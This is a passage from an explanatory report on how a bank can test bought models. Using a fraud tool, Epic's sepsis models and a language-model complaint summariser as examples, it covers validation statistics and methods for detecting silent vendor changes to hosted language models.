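| £31,000, after an earlier small payment to the same dealer | 540 |

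The score rises by 150 points between £10,000 and £30,000, then by 170 points over the next £1,000. An OCC handbook for examiners, since withdrawn but still good on testing, treated a large response to a small change as a possible sign of an unstable model. It also recommended changing several inputs together to reveal unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find where the model stops working.

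Based on the last row, Aldmoor could suggest that farmers pay a small deposit before a large purchase, so that far fewer of them have a payment held. But a thief who worked this out could do the same. Aldmoor could also run a test that changes only the customer's postcode, and ask the vendor for an explanation if the score changes much.

Sensitivity analysis shows how the tool's output changes with its inputs, but not whether those changes are right. For example, purchases just above £30,000 may really have been riskier in the vendor's data. Testers can vary only the inputs they know about and control. An invented customer with no spending history may also look suspicious to the tool whatever they buy. Even ten inputs with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, so Aldmoor has to test the few hundred that matter most to its customers and may miss one that the tool gets wrong.

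If the vendor refuses a test account, Aldmoor can search its own records for pairs of real payments that differ only in amount. This is slower and less reliable, because real payments nearly always differ in other ways too.

### Benchmarking against a simple rival

Aldmoor can write its own crude fraud rule in an afternoon. For example, it could hold any payment to a new shop that exceeds the customer's usual spending by some multiple. It then applies the rule to last year's payments and adjusts the multiple until the rule would have held 1,000 of them, the same number as the tool. Without that adjustment, either one could appear better simply by holding more. Suppose Aldmoor has 100 confirmed frauds from the year:

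| | Rule would have caught | Rule would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool caught | 50 | 20 |
| Tool missed | 5 | 25 |

The tool caught 70 frauds and the rule would have caught 55. The tool caught 20 that the rule would have missed, and missed 5 that the rule would have caught. If the two were equally good, a split this favourable to the tool would happen by chance about once in 500 tries, so the tool is very probably better than the rule. If the rule had done as well as the tool, Aldmoor might have questioned paying for the tool. The five frauds the tool missed but the rule would have caught are a reason to run both.

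The OCC warned that a difference from the benchmark does not prove the model wrong, and that a close match can give a bank a false degree of comfort. Two methods can easily miss the same cases, as the tool and the rule did here with 25 frauds. The comparison also favours the tool the bank already uses. Staff investigated every payment the tool held, but a fraud that only the rule would have held went through, and Aldmoor knows about it only if the customer complained.

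RiskSpan says that benchmarking a vendor's model against a competing one may be difficult when the product is unusual or the vendor built it on proprietary data. For loan-pricing models, RiskSpan uses its own commercial product as the benchmark, so if the results differ, either company's model could be wrong.

### Outcomes analysis: how many frauds does it take?

To test the 80% claim directly, Aldmoor waits perhaps three months for customers to report problems, then counts how many confirmed frauds the tool caught. It caught 70 out of 100. Chance alone could produce some shortfall, and the standard error measures how much to expect. If the tool catches 80% of frauds, the standard error for 100 frauds is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Aldmoor's result is ten points below the claim, or 2.5 standard errors. A tool that catches 80% would do this badly only about 1% of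 the time, so Aldmoor has good reason to challenge the vendor's figure.

A smaller bank with 20 confirmed frauds might find that the tool caught 14, the same 70% that Aldmoor saw. But with 20 frauds the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, so the result is only 1.1 standard errors below the claimed 80%. A tool that really catches 80% of frauds would catch 14 or fewer about one time in five. The smaller bank can conclude almost nothing from its result, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

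A bank can calculate in advance how many frauds it needs. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a true claim, and wants an 80% chance of detecting that the real rate is 70%. Those two choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of confirmed frauds is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

The answer depends heavily on how far the vendor has overstated the rate:

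| True catch rate, when the vendor claims 80% | Confirmed frauds needed | Time needed at 20 frauds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 419 | 21 years |
| 70% | 109 | 5½ years |
| 60% | 29 | 1½ years |
| 50% | 13 | 8 months |

(The formula is approximate, and rather rough in the last row.)

A small buyer can therefore detect a terrible tool within a year, but not a moderately oversold one. By the time it has collected 109 frauds, the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times, so the early cases will not show how well the current one works. With 20 frauds, the bank can reject the vendor's claim at the 5% level only if the tool catches 12 or fewer. A tool that catches 70% of frauds on average would do that less than a quarter of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence for the claim.

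Small buyers can estimate false alarms more reliably than the catch rate. Even a bank with 20 frauds a year may have a few hundred held payments, enough to estimate how often the tool holds honest customers' payments. For the catch rate, the bank can ask the vendor for results from similar banks, with the number of frauds as well as the percentages. The OCC advised banks not to take a vendor's validation report at face value, and a small bank that has to rely on one should at least check which customers it covered.

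### Frauds that nobody discovers

The calculation so far assumes that Aldmoor knows about all its frauds. It learns of a fraud only when staff check a payment the tool held or a customer complains about a strange charge. Some customers never notice a £9 charge on a busy statement. Nearly all undiscovered frauds are ones the tool missed, so leaving them out makes the tool look better than it is.

Suppose that besides the 70 frauds the tool caught and the 30 customers reported, there were 20 that nobody noticed. The true catch rate is 70 out of 120, or 58%. In general, if the tool catches a share r of frauds and someone eventually discovers a share d of the rest, Aldmoor will measure r / (r + (1 − r)d). A tool that catches 70% will appear to catch 80% if d is about 58%. More data does not correct this error. A bank with 10,000 confirmed frauds would get the same wrong answer with a narrower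 margin of uncertainty. The vendor's own 80% figure probably has the same flaw, unless the vendor can find frauds that the banks' customers overlook.

The remedy is to review payments that raised no alert. The OCC described this for software that detects money laundering, where no one can know the total amount of suspicious activity. It called reviewing the alerts "above-the-line" testing, and reviewing a sample of the activity without alerts "below-the-line" testing.

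To check the fraud tool, Aldmoor would telephone some customers whose payments went through and ask whether they made them. A random sample would be unbiased but inefficient. If staff checked 1,000 ordinary payments and found no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is up to 6,000 undiscovered frauds a year at a bank with two million annual payments. Aldmoor would find more fraud by sampling payments that scored between 700 and 900, but it would then miss frauds with low scores. It seems best to take most of the sample from the high scores and the rest at random, and to count the two parts separately.

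### Running the product in parallel

In a parallel run, the product works on live cases while staff work as before, without seeing its results. Aldmoor could have done this before it relied on the fraud tool. The tool would score every payment, the bank's old checks would decide which ones to hold, and the bank would compare the tool's scores with those decisions at the end.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested a model that predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill. The model comes from Epic, which mainly sells software for keeping patients' records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals calculated a minimum sample size and ran a locally trained version of the model for almost six months in 2024. It scored patients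 every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits, and clinicians saw none of the scores.

Dutta and colleagues tested the model against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending only on the definition. They measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUCs under the three definitions were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Aldmoor should expect its fraud results to depend on the definition too, because including payments that a criminal tricked the customer into making could change the catch rate considerably.

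Hidden scores in a parallel run can't influence what staff do, so the outcomes are a fairer test than those from a tool already in use. But the run doesn't show how staff will behave once they see the scores, and some customers will lose money in frauds that the tool had flagged. To reduce those losses, Aldmoor might let staff act on scores above 980 and hide the rest.

A buyer can also let the new model raise alerts while the old one runs silently in the background. Four other US health systems did this when they adopted Epic's revised sepsis model, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their clinicians already depended on the original model, so hiding both models' output from them was not feasible.

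A buyer often cannot do a parallel run of an embedded feature, because it is already running when someone finds it. Aldmoor can switch its complaint summariser on or off only for all desks at once. The nearest substitute is to run old complaints through a test account, which does not affect real customers.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented outside test of a closed vendor model examined the original version of Epic's sepsis tool, which came with the software hospitals bought from Epic to keep records. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

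The researchers examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adult patients at Michigan's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in documents and other data from Epic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

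Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so clinicians would have to examine about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* puts the figure at 15 for a system that alerts once per patient. If clinicians re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the figure would be 109. Doctors already knew about most of the cases the model found. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

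Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had answered a question less useful to a hospital.

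The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 patients that shows how much the timing of scores matters. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Aldmoor could overestimate its fraud tool's accuracy in the same way if it tested the tool on scores that the vendor had recalculated after customers called to block their cards.

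Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said its model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the formula and the inputs.

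The choice of threshold does affect how many alerts are correct. *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) gives Epic's own figures, in which 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. A hospital that read the list of inputs might have noticed that it included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. It would still have needed its own patients' outcomes to learn how much that mattered.

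Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Those researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic had, and measured an AUC of 0.83. Two careful tests of the same product therefore differed by 20 points, and the definition of sepsis probably explains much of the gap. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a nine-hospital study reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

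In 2022 Epic released a revised model that uses a different technique and that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at the four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time. The published criticism very likely contributed to the improvement.

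Staff would still have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more cases, or get many more alerts, than it expected. Wong and colleagues could also count only sepsis that doctors eventually treated, so their results leave out untreated cases, just as a bank's fraud data leave out frauds that nobody discovers.

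By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the revised model, and more than 100 still used the original. The improved version had been available for almost three years, and the Michigan results for four.

### How many hospitals test their models?

Unlike Michigan, most buyers do not have a medical school full of researchers. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that had built their own models were also more likely to test than those that used a model from their records vendor.

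Hospitals' testing of predictive AI increased by perhaps ten percentage points between 2023 and 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that, among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The 2023 shares are close to the figures of Nong and colleagues. The survey's headline figures for 2024 are higher, with 82% of these hospitals evaluating for accuracy, 74% evaluating for bias and 79% monitoring after installation, but they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Comparing the headline figures for accuracy and bias with those of Nong and colleagues would therefore overstate the increase, at 20 to 30 points.

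Nearly all the other hospitals in 2024 answered "don't know" rather than "no" (15% of all hospitals surveyed for accuracy and 21% for bias). The survey usually went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. If that person can't say whether anyone has tested a model, probably nobody is using the results.

The surveys also don't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital that checked 20 cases of sepsis and one that checked 2,552 could both truthfully answer "yes". Because 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, many of the untested models must have come with the software.

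### Features that write text

Aldmoor's summariser doesn't produce a score to compare with an outcome. A complaint can be summarised well in many ways, so a tester cannot mark the tool's summary wrong just because it differs from a reference summary. It is easier to agree on what makes a summary bad. For the complaints desk, a bad summary leaves out a fact that should change how the handler treats the customer, or adds a fact the customer never mentioned.

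The tester therefore needs real complaints from Aldmoor's own files, each with a short checklist that someone wrote before seeing the tool's summary. For the widow's letter, the checklist would contain the wrongly charged fee, her husband's death and her trouble with the bills. General test scores from the language-model company would be a poor substitute.

The set should contain far more of the unusual cases than chance would supply. If 2% of complaints mention a bereavement, a random sample of 300 would include about six. Aldmoor would do better to collect 100 letters of each important type and calculate the error rate for each type separately:

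| Type of complaint | Number in 1,000 complaints | Error rate in the test | Expected bad summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and service | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Debt | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Bereavement | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.3% | 23 |

The error rate for bereaved customers, who are among the people Aldmoor most wants to notice, is 13 times the overall rate of 2.3%, which sounds tolerable on its own. Even if the tool mentions the death in its summaries of all 60 bereavement letters in a test, it could still omit it up to 5% of the time.

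People have to do the grading, at least at first. Two of them should mark each summary against the checklist without seeing each other's marks. Suppose they agree that 84 summaries out of 100 are good and eight are bad, and disagree about the other eight. They agree 92% of the time, but on only half of the 16 summaries that either of them failed. In that case the checklist is too vague, and Aldmoor should fix it before drawing any conclusions. A second language model could do the marking more cheaply, but it may miss the same things as the first, so people would still need to check a sample of its marks.

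A language model may also summarize the same letter differently each time. If it omits the death one time in five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time and five tests will miss it about a third of the time, so important letters need to be tested many times.

The tests for the fraud tool still work on text, with some adaptation. For sensitivity analysis, Aldmoor can move the sentence about the husband's death from the first paragraph to the second page, or reword "died" as "I'm on my own now", and check whether the summary still mentions the death. As a benchmark, it can search letters for words such as "widow", "funeral" and "passed away". If the search finds more bereaved customers than the summaries mention, Aldmoor should put the search results on the handler's screen, whatever it decides about the summariser.

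Outcomes are harder to use. A handler who never learned of the death has no reason to record that anything went wrong, so the files will make the tool look good. Someone has to read the original letters for a sample of closed complaints and check whether each customer got the right treatment.

A bad summary can be harmless if the handler reads the letter anyway, and an accurate one can do harm if the handler relies on it and skips the rest. To measure the effect, Aldmoor could give the same 50 old complaints to two groups of handlers, show the summaries to only one group, and compare how often each applies the bereavement policy. This takes more staff time than grading summaries, but it tests whether they affect how handlers treat complaints, which is what Aldmoor cares about.

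### When testing is impossible

Sometimes a buyer cannot validate a model because the vendor refuses access, there are too few cases, or nobody has the time. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validating it. It suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the same advice suits the summariser.

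A limit on use works best when it doesn't depend on the model's own output. Aldmoor could have staff check every payment above £10,000 to a new recipient, even if the fraud tool gives it a score of 12. That would catch some of the large frauds that the tool misses. To reduce the harm from false alarms, Aldmoor could also let the tool delay payments but not refuse them. If the tool mistakenly flagged an honest customer's payment for a tractor, the customer would then wait an hour instead of losing the purchase.

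Human review is often the first control people propose, but it is easy to overrate. If 100 long complaints arrive each day and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes more than one person's eight-hour day. If a rule requires handlers to read every letter in full, some under pressure will read only the summary and confirm that they read the whole letter. Similarly, if seven out of eight sepsis alerts are false, even conscientious staff may start to ignore them.

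Aldmoor can test whether its reviewers are checking summaries against the letters. If they have accepted 500 summaries in a row without a correction, either the tool is excellent or the reviewers are not reading the letters. A training exercise with 20 deliberately faulty summaries would show which. Reviewers also need the original letter on the same screen, because they cannot spot a missing fact from the summary alone.

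The remaining option is to switch the feature off. Buyers should do this more often, but they should first ask what staff would lose. Losing the fraud tool would be serious, so Aldmoor is better off keeping the imperfect tool and adding checks around it.

Aldmoor plans to validate the summariser in January 2027 and has told handlers to read every letter in full until then. Handlers who do so save almost no time by using the summaries, and any who rely on the summaries instead put the next bereaved customer at risk. Aldmoor therefore loses very little by turning the summariser off until January.

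## How can a buyer tell that a vendor has changed the model?

Suppose the summariser passes its validation in January 2027 and Aldmoor switches it back on. In March, Corvane, which runs the language model, replaces Text 4.1 with a newer version. The complaints screen looks the same, but the validation report now describes a model that Aldmoor no longer uses. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in an audit result for a rented language model shows that the result is out of date.

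The new version may well be better on average but worse on some kinds of complaint. Suppose it halves the error rate on complaints about fees and service, from 1% to 0.5%, but doubles the rate on letters that mention a bereavement, from 5% to 10%. In every 1,000 complaints, Aldmoor would get four or five fewer bad summaries about fees and service and one more about a bereavement, so its overall error rate would fall even though it missed twice as many bereaved customers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models that judge search results, where newer versions got some cases wrong that older ones had got right. Small updates tended to cause fewer of these new errors than major ones.

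### Why hosted products make silent changes easy

Aldmoor has nothing to install or approve when the model changes. Pellworth's suite sends each complaint to Corvane with a model name, and Corvane decides which model that name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, followed one such name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

They define a silent update as one without public disclosure, so DeepSeek's changes would not count, because the company listed them in its release notes. That definition is too narrow for a buyer two contracts away. If Corvane announces a change on its website and Pellworth doesn't pass the announcement on, the change is silent for Aldmoor.

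Abraham and Bucknall also scored nine model companies on what they disclose. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a model name that always refers to the same version, and only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. Eight keep release notes, which cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves.

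Fixing the model version doesn't prevent every change. The model company can compress the model to save money, adjust its safety filter or move it to different hardware under the same version name, and ordinary faults can also change the output. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Older kinds of scoring have the same problem. In 2022, a coding error at the credit bureau Equifax altered customers' scores.

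### Watching the live scores

Banks have long monitored credit scores with the population stability index, which compares how scores are spread now with how they were spread at validation. The bank divides the scores into bands. For each band, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. For Aldmoor's fraud tool, the calculation might be:

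| Score band | Share at validation | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| 100 to 299 | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0 |
| 300 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Index | | | 0.063 |

Conventionally, an index below 0.1 needs no action, so Aldmoor would do nothing even though the top band has grown by half. The 0.1 threshold is a rule of thumb that does not depend on how much data the bank has. Aldmoor's tool scores about 167,000 payments a month, so chance alone would almost never produce an index of 0.063. A small buyer that sorts 100 scores into ten bands would get an index of about 0.09 on average even if nothing had changed.

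The index is also nearly useless for the payments Aldmoor cares about most, the few that the tool holds. The tool holds about 1,000 of two million payments a year. If a new model doubled that to 2,000, the index would rise by less than 0.001, so Aldmoor should count the held payments as well.

More fundamentally, the index cannot distinguish a changed model from changed customers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that banks use such measures to check whether current customers still resemble those the developer used to build the score. That works when the bank knows the model hasn't changed. Aldmoor doesn't know this, so higher scores in August could come from a new model or from farmers buying machinery before the harvest. It can calculate the same index for the inputs it knows, such as amounts and types of shop. If those are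 stable and the scores have moved, the model is the more likely cause. But if a new model raised farmers' scores and lowered students' scores so that every band kept its share, the index would be zero.

### Rerunning the same cases

Aldmoor keeps a fixed panel of test cases, which it runs through the product at validation and again later. Because the cases are the same, any difference in the results can't come from a change in customers, so it must come from the product or from chance.

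A model change is easiest to detect in the fraud tool. If the buyer runs the same 200 invented payments, with invented histories, through it every week, the scores should stay the same. One changed score is reason enough to call the vendor. The exception is a tool that also uses live information, such as recent fraud at a particular shop, because its scores can change even if the model hasn't.

For the summariser, the panel is 200 old complaints with the checklists that Aldmoor wrote for validation. The results might be:

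| | Right in March | Wrong in March |
|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong in January | 4 | 16 |

The tool got 180 of the 200 complaints right in January and 170 in March. Both tests used the same complaints, so Aldmoor can ignore the 182 results that did not change and look at the 18 that did. This matters because a drop of that size would be unremarkable between two unrelated samples of 200. Of the 18, 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the model were the same, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test squares the difference between them and divides by their sum, which gives (14 − 4)² / (14 + 4) = 100/18, or about 5.6. An unchanged model would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, or 3% by an exact calculation, which is better for numbers this small.

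Someone should also read the 14 letters. If nine of them mention a death, Aldmoor has a serious problem whatever the test shows. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each type of risk, so that good results on easy cases can't hide bad ones elsewhere.

### False alarms

A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Aldmoor could cut the chance per test to 0.1%, which would lower the chance of at least one false alarm a year to about 5%. But then 18 changed cases would have to split at least 17 to 1 before anyone investigated, and the 14-to-4 result would be missed.

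It is probably better to run the panel again after a first alarm, since two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 400 weeks. This works only if the January results are typical, because an unusually good run in January would make every later run look worse. Aldmoor should therefore run the panel several times at the start.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 very short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence across runs, using a method designed for repeated checking. In controlled trials, it detected a switch to a new model, a new version or a compressed model on the next run. It needed 18 runs to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

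A language model's output can also vary when the model hasn't changed. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove chance, one small OpenAI model gave distinct answers in about 24% of repeated runs, according to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026). A buyer that compared summaries word for word would raise a false alarm every week. Grading each summary as right or wrong removes most of this variation. The rest should go both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so McNemar's test can account for it.

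The test fails if Aldmoor fills its panel only with cases that the tool got right the first time, which is a natural thing to do. Suppose the tool got 10 of those 200 right by luck and gets them wrong on the second run. No case can change from wrong to right, so the split is 10 to 0. Under the test, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance would be about 1 in 500, even though the model had not changed.

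Researchers can also mistake chance variation for a model change. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test and the second failed one, and they took this as a sign that the model had silently changed. But they had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure at least as well.

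### Research on language-model services

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this subject widely known. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked which were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance cannot explain shifts this large, because when the researchers asked the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

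Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled by date, though later writers often cite their results as evidence of silent change. The results are more useful as a warning about how test panels are chosen. The June version called nearly every number composite, so it would score about 50% on a panel where half the numbers are prime, but nearly 100% on a panel of only composite numbers.

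*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The tester sends the same set of about 25 prompts to two services, or to one service at two times, and collects about ten answers to each prompt. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens (words or pieces of words) match.

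Suppose two answers from the same month, whether January or March, match on average in 20 of 50 positions, but a January answer and a March answer match in only 14. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. The tester then shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see what chance could produce. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, something has probably changed.

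In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%. It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, but the rate was about 75% for close relatives within Meta's Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve particular models) from nine companies offering Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

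In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from the same test. It detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when the company used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests. Classifiers trained to tell full models from compressed ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Text-only tests therefore seem good at detecting a different model but poor at detecting a slightly altered one. Buyers can tolerate some missed changes, because a change too small to show in the text will often be too small to matter.

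A buyer can detect much smaller changes using log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each possible token is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is a little under one change per endpoint per year, so a buyer who tested weekly at the 5% significance level might get three false alarms for every real change. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace supply log probabilities. Two of the companies they asked about suspected changes declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

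A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers look for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two tokens. A tiny change to the model then makes one of those tokens disappear from the replies. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a company's public notice that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

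Other recent tests identify which model is answering, mainly to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they tend to pick. Their test takes 250 requests, costs less than five US cents and detected most swaps among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on the obscure facts each model can recall. It detected all 155 substitutions in the paper's own trials and found 7 of 28 real endpoints inconsistent with the advertised model.

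Models sold by unauthorised resellers may not be the ones advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An established vendor would probably not buy from such a reseller, but Aldmoor has only Pellworth's word for where its summaries come from.

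### When the buyer sees only the finished product

Nearly all these tests work only if the tester can send any prompt directly to the model. Aldmoor can only submit a complaint and read a three-sentence summary. It cannot set the temperature or see log probabilities, and Pellworth's suite may not summarise an input as short as the letter "x".

The suite also wraps each complaint in instructions that Aldmoor has never seen, and the tests are very sensitive to such text. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that adding a single blank space as a hidden instruction made Gao's test wrongly reject three of five unchanged models. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), the test also rejected genuine models in 55% to 100% of trials when it compared answers from late in a conversation with answers from new conversations. Asking the model its name doesn't help, since DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64%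 of new conversations.

Some evidence suggests that a buyer can identify the model by questioning the application. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight questions, even inside applications with unknown instructions. However, in *AgentProv*, an adapted version of this method wrongly rejected two of the five unchanged models when the hidden instructions resembled those of a customer-service product. The method also needs an application that answers questions, and a summariser would probably just summarise them.

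Aldmoor's best option is to compare the product's current output with its past output. It could save ten summaries of each of 25 complaints in January, collect ten more of each in March and apply Gao's test to the two sets. A positive result wouldn't show whether Corvane had changed the model or Pellworth had changed its instructions. Aldmoor would need to know that to decide whom to complain to, but it has to retest either way.

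### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is for Pellworth to use a fixed version of Corvane's model and tell Aldmoor which one. But Aldmoor can't check that Pellworth is using that version, and the version number doesn't cover Pellworth's own instructions to the model. Special hardware could prove which model is running. Cai and colleagues describe secure processors that certify this, and found that they reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load. Corvane would have to adopt these processors, and Pellworth would have to pass the certificates on to Aldmoor.

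Aldmoor can ask for advance notice in its contract, but the notice is useful only if it leads to a test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the provider, model version, instructions or underlying documents change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an AI agent as soon as its model changes until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for riskier agents. Suspension would be reasonable for the summariser, but Aldmoor would have to keep the fraud tool running, with extra checks, while it tested the new model.

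Aldmoor also needs to test regularly for unannounced changes. If grading a summary takes two minutes, grading the full panel of 200 every week would take nearly seven hours. A quicker routine is to run 50 bereavement letters each week, have software check whether each summary mentions the death, and save the full panel for announced changes and alarms. The contract should explicitly permit this testing. Six of the nine model companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or have broader terms on competing products that might cover it, and a vendor may copy such terms into its own contracts.

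Even a fixed version is eventually retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, so two vendors using the same model could have had deadlines 143 days apart. Aldmoor should ask for the retirement date that applies to Pellworth's suite and record it in the inventory. If Corvane gives 30 days' notice and a full validation takes six weeks, Aldmoor will miss the deadline by almost two weeks unless it has prepared the cases in advance. It can keep the summariser off from the day of the change until the new model passes.

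## Where did bank checks on vendor models fail?

Banks' listing, testing and monitoring of bought models can fail in several ways. A bank may never list a model, or may decide that the software doesn't count as one. It may trust the vendor's documents instead of testing, or miss a change that the vendor makes after the tests. A fault in a popular product can also affect many banks on the same day. There is little public evidence on any of these failures, and there seems to be no public case of a listing or classification failure in which a bought model caused the damage.

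### Models that nobody listed

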